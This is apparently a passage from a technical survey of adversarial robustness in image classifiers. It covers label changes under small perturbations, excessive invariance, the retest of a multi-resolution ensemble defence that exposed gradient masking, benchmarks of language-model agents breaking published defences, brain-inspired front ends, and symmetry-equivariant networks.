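The ceiling could be a quirk of the formula, or some of the altered images may no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three gave the original label for about 64% of these images, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did so for 44%. If people classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

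The team called an image invalid unless at least two of the four classifiers, or one person who felt confident, gave the original label. This made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. The rest showed nothing clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, and people's would be an estimated 96.46%.

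This is reasonable evidence that the label can change within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but the 90% figure is weak. The three researchers knew the purpose of the study and are a poor sample of people. They also made mistakes on the unaltered images, which were unusually hard. Their reported accuracies imply that 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without any attack.

More importantly, the attack searched for changes that would fool a network, and some of these happened to fool people too. A search for changes that fool people might find many more, so Bartoldson and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound. The figure also depends on which network the attack targeted. They cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which images altered to fool a robust network misled people more than images altered to fool an ordinary one. This difference may be why Veerabadran and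 colleagues found so few errors when people classified altered photographs one at a time, even with changes of 16/255. The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly luck.

Newer evidence is limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on another defended classifier, with changes also limited to 8/255, "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but it gives no count. A larger survey, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), asked 330 people only whether they could tell that an image had been altered, and people can notice an alteration while still seeing the same thing in the picture.

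### Two opposite errors

If the label can change inside the norm ball, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the consequences. They write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label people would give, and start from an image $x$ on which the two agree. An altered image $x^*$ within a distance $\epsilon$ can then expose either of two errors:

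- Over-sensitivity: the classifier's answer changes, so $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, on the assumption that people's label has not.
- Excessive invariance: the classifier's answer stays the same, $f(x^*) = f(x)$, although people now see another class, $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$.

The second definition excludes images that people can't label, so turning a digit into a grey blur doesn't count. Robust accuracy measures only over-sensitivity. If a change turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still outputs 3, that counts as correct because the image's label in the benchmark is still 3.

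The idea of excessive invariance comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge, who showed in 2018 that an ordinary network's internal activations can stay the same while an image changes from one class into another. They put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues needed a limit because they studied the classifier's final answers rather than its internal activations. Without one, replacing a picture of an 8 with an unrelated digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 would count as an attack.

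Two findings suggest that robust networks ignore less. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others in which adversarial training made it harder to find two images of different classes with nearly the same activations in a late layer, and Feather and colleagues found that it made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. These findings are consistent with the fact that adversarial training explicitly trains a network to give the same answer throughout the norm ball, because two images can produce clearly different activations and still get the same answer.

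### Why a better radius doesn't solve the problem

One might hope to avoid both errors by choosing $\epsilon$ carefully. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this fails whenever the measure of distance disagrees with people about similarity. They call a distance aligned with people's labels if, starting from any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of another class:

$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2)$$

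Straight-line distance between pixel values does not reliably track whether an edit changes what an image shows. In one example, an edit of length 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch clearly visible.

Suppose this edit is the shortest one that changes the label. If the designer trains for robustness at a radius below 19, the training does not cover noise slightly longer than that radius, and such noise may stop the classifier from recognising the bird. If the radius is above 19, the ball contains the pineapple, and training teaches the classifier to label it a goldfinch. Every radius therefore allows one of these errors. The length of the shortest label-changing edit also varies between images, while the usual limits are the same for all of them.

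The obvious remedy is a better distance. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof runs in both directions:

- Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Take one labelled example of each class, and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The example of the correct class is always nearer than the others, so this classifier never makes a mistake. For digits, ten labelled images would be enough.
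- Suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same answer and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

The proof is correct, but alignment is a very strong condition. It requires any picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat, in any pose and any light, than to any picture of a dog. Adversarial training only requires the label to stay constant in a small region around each training image. A distance could satisfy this weaker condition without solving the whole task.

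The argument about the radius has a similar limit. When the radius is too small, the classifier may misread the noisy goldfinch, but it may also have learned from other training images what goldfinches look like. So robustness within a norm ball cannot guarantee that a classifier avoids both errors, though a classifier might still avoid both.

### Turning a 3 into a 5

To measure excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues needed altered images that people would label differently from the originals. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which classifiers withstood large changes.

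Their program takes a digit and searches the training images for the most similar digit of another class. It first rotates the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants them and resizes them, since none of this should change which digit they show. It then moves the original towards the match. If the limit is on how many pixels may change, the program groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and keeps the one that a generative model of digits rates as most convincing. In one case, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. If the limit is on how much each pixel may change, the program blends the two digits as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

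Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white:

| Digits | Successful alterations |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Automated, few pixels changed (median 25) | 55% |
| Automated, changes up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| Hand-made, changes up to 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
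| Automated, changes up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| Hand-made, changes up to 0.4 per pixel | 88% |

At 0.4, someone with an image editor can nearly always change the digit that people see. The automated search finds far fewer cases, so its success rates measure how well the search works more than how often the label can change.

### Robust classifiers against an undefended one

The team then tested six classifiers on the automated digits that people had relabelled. Two of them, ABS and Binary-ABS, classify a digit by how well a generative model of each class accounts for it. The first column of figures gives ordinary robust accuracy at 0.3, which counts the original label as correct. The other columns give the share of relabelled digits for which the classifier's label matched the one people gave.

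| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement, changes up to 0.3 (21 digits) | Agreement, changes up to 0.4 (37 digits) | Agreement, few pixels changed (55 digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 distance up to 2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Defence against changes to few pixels | 8% | 19% | 27% | 38% |
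| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, on every set of digits. The two that best withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel agreed with people on none of the 21 digits altered within that limit. But the sets are small, and the undefended network also did poorly on those digits, agreeing with people on only 7 of the 21 (33%). Some of the alterations are also larger than a classifier was built to resist, or of a different kind, so low agreement there does not contradict its designers' claims.

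The classifiers in the table also differ in more than their robustness, so a second experiment, which varied only the size of the changes allowed in training, is more convincing. The team trained networks of one design against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel, with $\epsilon$ ranging from 0 to 0.4. The larger $\epsilon$ was, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled digits, and even networks trained with a nonzero $\epsilon$ below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

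However, robustness did not extend to changes larger than those used in training. A network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4. One trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 6% at 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended network on the digits that people had relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more. So a network can become excessively invariant to larger changes without becoming robust to them.

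Certificates do not protect against these errors. In 2019 Huan Zhang and colleagues published a classifier that provably gives the correct answer for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automated digits at that limit, including those that people had not relabelled, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof, but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

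The two figures almost exactly match the share of digits on which the alteration had failed to change people's minds, which was 63% for the automated set and 12% for the hand-made one, as expected of a classifier that hardly ever changes its answer. The figures therefore measure how well the alterations worked on people, and a better search would have lowered the 63%. The proof correctly shows that the classifier's answer cannot change, but it is a mistake to assume that the answer should stay the same.

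### Overly robust features

Tramèr and colleagues use overly robust features to explain how a network can learn to ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still read ordinary digits well. These features are the counterpart of the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. An overly robust feature predicts the label in the dataset and withstands large changes, but people don't use it to decide what an image shows. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this count should be of very little use for recognising an 8. But in MNIST, where the digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, it is a fairly good clue and survives changes of 0.4.

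An even simpler trick works on MNIST because its images contain almost no grey. A classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a black or white pixel. It would be almost perfectly robust to changes of up to 0.4, and it would give the original answer for every digit that people had relabelled.

Tramèr and colleagues also built an artificial task in which both errors appear. The label $z$ is either −1 or +1. The first measurement is always $z/2$, and its sign defines the correct answer. The second is usually $z$, but sometimes $-z$. The remaining $d$ measurements, where $d$ is large, are noisy, and each depends only very weakly on $z$.

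Outside the dataset, the second measurement is nearly useless. In the example setting, it matches the label 50.5% of the time. But people who compile datasets tend to remove odd cases, which makes accidental clues more reliable. Suppose it matches 95% of the time in the dataset. A classifier that uses only this measurement is then right 95% of the time there, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 reverses the first measurement, and with it the correct answer. So although the classifier is robust to changes of 0.99, an attacker allowed changes that large can make it wrong on every input.

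The most accurate classifier for the same dataset makes the opposite error. It puts some weight on the many faint measurements, so changing each of them by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to make it fail. Test accuracy reveals neither problem, because the test data come from the same clean source as the training data.

One remedy is to use prior knowledge. A designer who knows that the task's second measurement is irrelevant can randomise it in the training data, which forces the classifier to rely on the first. For digits, the designer knows that small shifts and rotations don't change which digit an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit a little and then changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. For each training digit, the program tried ten random combinations of shift and rotation, ran a 40-step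 attack on each, and trained the network on the worst result.

These networks were much harder to make robust at large values of $\epsilon$. That is a good sign, since high robust accuracy at such values means giving answers that people consider wrong. On the relabelled digits, their answers also matched people's labels more often than those of networks trained without shifts and rotations. But the networks trained for large changes still did worse than the undefended one. The test was also favourable, because the program that altered the digits had used rotated and shifted training images. Knowledge of two symmetries reduced the excessive invariance without removing it, probably because many accidental clues in MNIST are unrelated to shifts or rotations.

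### Beyond handwritten digits

These experiments allowed changes of up to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10 and about nineteen times the 4/255 used on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues accept that MNIST is a poor dataset for many purposes, but they expect the same trade-off to appear elsewhere once networks can withstand larger changes. They cite findings on how much a colour image can be altered before its label starts to change. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, and 32/255 is enough to move an image gradually from one class to another. Some designers had already tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand 32/255. On ImageNet, a pattern of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also one of the classes.

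All of these are above the usual limits. The evidence at 8/255 comes mainly from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Their preliminary results also suggest that the attacks used during training produce such images. If so, today's adversarial training teaches networks some wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

This does not establish that the networks have become excessively invariant. All 727 images come from successful attacks, in which the network changed its answer. In the 39% where most people made the same mistake, the network's answer changed along with theirs, which is the reverse of excessive invariance, and the benchmark counted it as a failure. Evidence of excessive invariance would be images among the other 7,371 that people now read differently and the network does not. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed there were no such images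 and did not show any of the 7,371 to people. Attacking the network would not be a good way to find them either. The right test would repeat what Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, by looking for changes within 8/255 that alter people's answers and then checking whether the network's answer changes too.

The problem may be milder on photographs than on digits. The limits are much smaller, and photographs are full of intermediate shades, so a network cannot undo an attack by rounding every pixel to black or white. But even small training limits made the digit classifiers worse, and curated photographs contain accidental clues too. The question has hardly been studied for ImageNet at 4/255. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a classifier's answer unchanged, still describes whether robustness to small changes helps against them as an open question.

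## A defence modelled on eye movements, and its retest

Adversarial training teaches a network what to ignore by showing it altered images. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) instead tried to make a network robust by imitating how people look at things. When someone looks at a cat, their eyes keep moving, so the brain receives a stream of slightly shifted views, some of them blurred. A network usually learns from one full-resolution picture with a label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that this difference helps explain why a network's decision boundaries differ from ours. Their classifier seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training, but most of that apparent robustness disappeared under a stronger test.

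### Many views of one image

The eye makes small, involuntary movements called microsaccades, of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). At the centre of its view, the eye can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccades shift the image by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan guessed that they also make vision more robust. Larger eye movements shift an object between the centre of the view and the edge, where vision is blurrier and less sensitive to colour.

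To imitate this, their program makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the small copies and stacks all four into one input, which the network learns to classify. Each pixel of the smallest copy represents a block of 8 × 8 original pixels, so fine noise mostly averages out there. An attack should therefore have to change broad shapes or colours, which people would notice too.

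The second idea is to have the network's layers vote on the label. The researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of each layer. When an attack made the whole network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on all but the last few layers still mostly classified it as a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected nearby layers. To change the vote, an attacker would have to change the predictions of many layers at once. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to change all the layers' predictions together.

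An ordinary average would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest by being extremely confident. The researchers therefore combined the votes with a procedure they call CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median or the third-highest of the remaining scores. The class with the largest result wins.

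Suppose two layers score "cat" 2 and "dog" 0, while a fooled layer scores "cat" 0 and "dog" 10. The averages are 1.3 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", so the one fooled layer is enough to make the answer "dog". After step 1 of CrossMax, the scores are 0, 0 and −10 for "cat" and −2, −2 and 0 for "dog". Step 2 changes nothing, because each class already has a top score of 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax picks "cat".

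### The first results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 that had already learned ImageNet and trained it briefly on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They then ran the version of AutoAttack meant for classifiers with random components, with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracies they reported, with and without a short period of adversarial training:

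| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Layers also combined by CrossMax | 53.1% | 67.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Best leaderboard entry at the time | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so each could be off by about 8 points in either direction, which is too imprecise to rank the defence against the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. But the CIFAR-100 figures come mostly from 512 images and looked like a clear improvement.

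The altered images were perhaps more persuasive than the numbers. When the researchers allowed large changes, of up to 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. An attack that started from plain grey produced recognisable objects, whereas attacks on an ordinary network produce noise. The researchers proposed that a classifier whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. They also tested CrossMax with steps left out or reordered, and concluded that it was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

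### How a classifier can hide its gradient

A robust classifier has its decision boundary farther from the image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that gradient masking doesn't move the boundary and only disrupts the gradients that attacks follow. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 4 before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't use it to find an adversarial example. But a change of 8 steps out of 255 still moves every rounded value by two levels, and the right combination of such changes may fool the classifier as easily as before.

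*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can have this effect. Operations such as rounding, or numerical errors, can make the gradient wrong or non-existent. Randomness can make it different each time. A very long chain of computations can make it vanish or explode. All of these can happen unintentionally. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in networks that used no rounding or similar operations and had a well-defined gradient at every step.

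Randomness is often the easiest of these to see through. Let $t$ be a random alteration of the image $x$, and $f$ the function the attack is trying to raise. Then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the random alterations. A single noisy gradient may be almost useless, but the average of many gives the slope of the classifier's average behaviour, which an attacker needs.

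The 2018 paper also lists five signs that a test has suffered from masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack that makes no use of the gradient does better than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random sampling within the norm ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
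- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of the third sign. One of its classifiers for paper ballots kept 16% accuracy under a many-step attack that could set every pixel to any value. With that much freedom, the best attack had to reduce accuracy to 0%, so the researchers treated the result as a fault in their attack and looked for a better one. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradient.

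### The retest

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with its designers' public code and found severe masking. They plotted the loss across a flat slice of image space, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. The surface had so many spikes that an attack following the slope would soon get stuck. Most of the spikes disappeared when they held the random noise and shifts fixed, so they came from the randomness and not from the network itself.

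A second check tested the attack used in the original evaluation. It followed a method that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022, which retrains a classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then find one every time, but this one succeeded in only 60% of cases.

CrossMax was the other source of masking. Replacing it with a plain average made the classifier much easier to attack. To test whether CrossMax had provided real robustness, the team gave the full defence the altered images that had fooled the averaged version. Many fooled it too, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.0% to 32.6%. Attacks that followed the gradient through CrossMax could not find these adversarial examples.

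Attacks that took account of both problems gave these results, on 100 test images per dataset and with the same limit of 8/255:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Strongest adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An undefended network would score about 0%, so the design seems to provide some robustness. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 still scores 44%. The retest covered only single networks without adversarial training, because the designers had not released the larger versions for which they reported 72% and 78%. Those versions may be somewhat more robust, but they rely even more heavily on CrossMax, and their scores were measured only with AutoAttack.

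### Fort's reply, and the readable images

The first version of this retest, by four of the seven researchers, wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort found the error in December 2024 and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change allowed therefore grew from 8/255 to about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could in principle reach 160/255. The team acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table uses the corrected figures. For the new version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

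A stronger version of the defence kept a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack, which stayed within the limit. He called the result preliminary. It is higher than the retest's 13.6%, either because the network was better or because the attack was weaker. It is still less than half of the 48% first reported, so the two sides are closer on this point than the dispute suggests.

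Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count against the classifier, because they change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience an altered image of a house that the classifier had taken for a road, and one of the sea that it had taken for a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the classifier. Two hand-picked images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, especially since Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with networks depends heavily on the options offered. The effect would also have to be very large to rescue the original claim, because the adapted attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 78 points. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their own robust network, they judged that only about 7% of the images no longer fit their original labels.

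In the retest, Zhang and colleagues found that some of the small changes made by their own attack were also clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, although others were not. They concluded that using several resolutions has merit for visualising what a network has learned and for generating and editing images. But readable changes do not imply robustness, even though many robust networks produce them. ME-Net, an earlier defence and one of the thirteen that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* bypassed, also had interpretable gradients and turned out to be only slightly robust.

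An experiment in the original paper suggests why. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary, undefended classifiers together, but built each change as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, with added noise and shifts. The results were recognisable pictures of the target class. They also used this method with CLIP to turn a portrait of Isaac Newton into recognisable portraits of Albert Einstein and Nikola Tesla. Readability can therefore come from the search method, even when the classifier's boundaries lie very close to every image. A long search that favours broad shapes may pass many unreadable adversarial examples before it reaches a convincing apple.

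### A record of broken defences

Defences had failed in this way for years. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on commercial models. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks completely defeated six of those, reducing the accuracy of each to below 10%, and partly defeated the seventh. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

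In response, more designers tested their own defences against adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* showed through thirteen cases that this testing did not help much. Designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they needed no new techniques. Many defences that added something to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst changes. These findings are a further reason to doubt the 78% reported for the eye-movement defence.

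These studies do not show how often defences fail in general. The 2020 team chose its thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, though it reported the results for all of them. Still, by 2025 analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, and Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from adversarial training, every defence without a mathematical guarantee has eventually been broken. Readers have good reason to distrust a high robust accuracy until people with no stake in the defence have tried to lower it.

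Such people are scarce, and much of the work is tedious. The 2020 team thought that nobody could automate it, because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how far language models could do so. They began with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' effort, which makes these claims hard to check. The final benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and has to produce images that defeat it.

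In the final version of that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with untidy research code. A success on the benchmark does not prove that the published defence is broken, since the team may have run a simplified version or chosen poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training, but in the March version, giving the agent the attack paper barely improved its success rate.

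Even so, 37% is evidence that adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. If so, a designer could run such an agent on a defence before publishing it and find the weak point first.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues followed biology more literally with VOneNet. It replaces the first layers of an image network with a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its parts. Each of the model's Gabor filters responds to stripes of one orientation and width, which the designers drew at random from the ranges measured in real neurons. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple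 cells, which respond to a pattern in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. VOneNet then adds noise like that of real neurons and passes the result to an ordinary network. Training adjusts this later network but leaves the filters fixed.

This prior is much more specific than "look several times at several resolutions", and Mumuni and Mumuni describe the resulting gain in adversarial robustness as remarkable. They also report that removing the filters for fine stripes made the network less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur. Later designers combined several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of attack or damage. Others dropped the hand-built front end and trained a network jointly on ImageNet and on recordings from macaque visual cortex. After this training, the network gave more weight to the important regions of an image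 and less to irrelevant changes.

The retest of the eye-movement defence raises a concern about the noise in VOneNet, which can hide gradients whether or not it resembles the noise in neurons. The 2024 study removed this noise when it adapted VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images, and also modelled the stages of vision before the cortex. It still found a gain in robustness, so noise cannot be the whole explanation for the benefits of such front ends. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the resemblance to V1 matters, and that a front end which is only loosely similar does not bring the benefit. Its tests included 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. This damage was not chosen to fool the network, so robustness to it is useful but does not replace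 testing with an adaptive attack.

Copying the brain's filters also doesn't guarantee closer agreement with human perception. In Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments, the AlexNet with such filters did worse than the one that only smoothed its images.

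## Building in indifference to shifts, rotations and scale

Copying the visual system is an indirect way to supply prior knowledge, because no one knows which of its features matter. Symmetries are a more definite form of prior knowledge. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone shifts it three pixels left or tilts it slightly, and a designer can build this fact into a classifier. This protects the classifier well against attackers who shift or tilt the image. Whether it also helps against small changes to the pixel values is much less clear, and in several experiments it made networks easier to fool.

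### Three ways to supply a symmetry

The simplest way to build in this indifference is data augmentation, in which a network trains on randomly shifted, rotated or resized copies of its images, with the original labels. The network usually learns to treat the copies alike, but nothing guarantees that it will do so for copies of a new image. Tramèr and colleagues found that training with shifts and rotations reduced excessive invariance in digit classifiers without removing it.

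Another way is to run a classifier on transformed copies of the input and average the scores:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(g\cdot x)$$

Here $G$ is a complete set of transformations, such as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, $|G|$ is the number of transformations in it, and $g\cdot x$ is the image after transformation $g$. Rotating the input by 90 degrees produces the same four copies in a different order, so the average stays exactly the same. This is guaranteed only if the average includes every copy, which can take a lot of computation. For example, a cyclic shift moves an image and brings the pixels that leave one edge back in at the opposite edge. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 cyclic shifts, so an exact average takes 1,024 runs of the network.

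Averaging a network's answers over randomly altered copies of an image probably does little against ordinary pixel attacks. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network trained with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, using pixel changes of up to 16/255. They then applied the same kinds of random alteration to the attacked images. The network still gave the attack's target answer about 95% of the time, so averaging would rarely restore the correct one. The alterations did mostly disable adversarial examples that exploited a flaw peculiar to one network.

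The third way is to build the network from equivariant layers, whose outputs change predictably when the input is transformed:

$$f(g\cdot x) = \rho(g)\, f(x)$$

where $\rho(g)$ is the matching change to the output. An ordinary convolutional layer does this for shifts because it applies the same small filter at every position. If a vertical edge moves three pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves three pixels to the right. A rotation-equivariant layer applies each filter in several orientations, and a scale-equivariant layer applies the same filters to resized copies of the image. If the network then averages the responses over all positions and orientations, its answer is invariant, even for images unlike any in the training set.

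The guarantee holds only if every layer preserves the symmetry, and most convolutional networks break it when they reduce the resolution. A layer that keeps every second value keeps different values if its input shifts by one pixel. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) derives a rule from earlier work, under which a network that halves its resolution five times is guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

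### Attacks that move the image

An attacker can exploit this gap without changing any colours. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, let an attacker choose the worst cyclic shift from a grid of possibilities. They tested two sizes of XCiT, an image network of the transformer type, in three versions. One was the ordinary network. Another used adaptive sampling, which chooses the values to keep by their content, so that whole-pixel shifts make no difference. The third was alias-free, meaning that it removes fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and it also replaces other parts that break the symmetry. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet:

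| Network | Unshifted images | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small XCiT, ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Small XCiT, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small XCiT, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Nano XCiT, ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Nano XCiT, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano XCiT, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

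The smaller ordinary network lost almost 20 points to shifts alone, while the alias-free version lost about one. Adaptive sampling protected perfectly against whole-pixel shifts, as designed, but less well against half-pixel shifts.

Results for rotations are similar. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant networks much less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the gain was large for small shifts and rotations but only marginal for attacks that distort parts of the image locally. These local distortions are also geometric changes, but the symmetries built into the network don't include them.

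### One white dot and one black dot

Singla and colleagues built a simple task in which shift invariance makes a classifier fragile. One class is a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other is the same image with a black dot. Each image has $d$ pixels. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1.

Let $w_i$ be the weight that a linear classifier gives to pixel value $x_i$. If the squares of the weights sum to 1, the difference between two images' scores equals the distance between them measured at right angles to the boundary. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest score in the other, and the best boundary runs through the middle of it.

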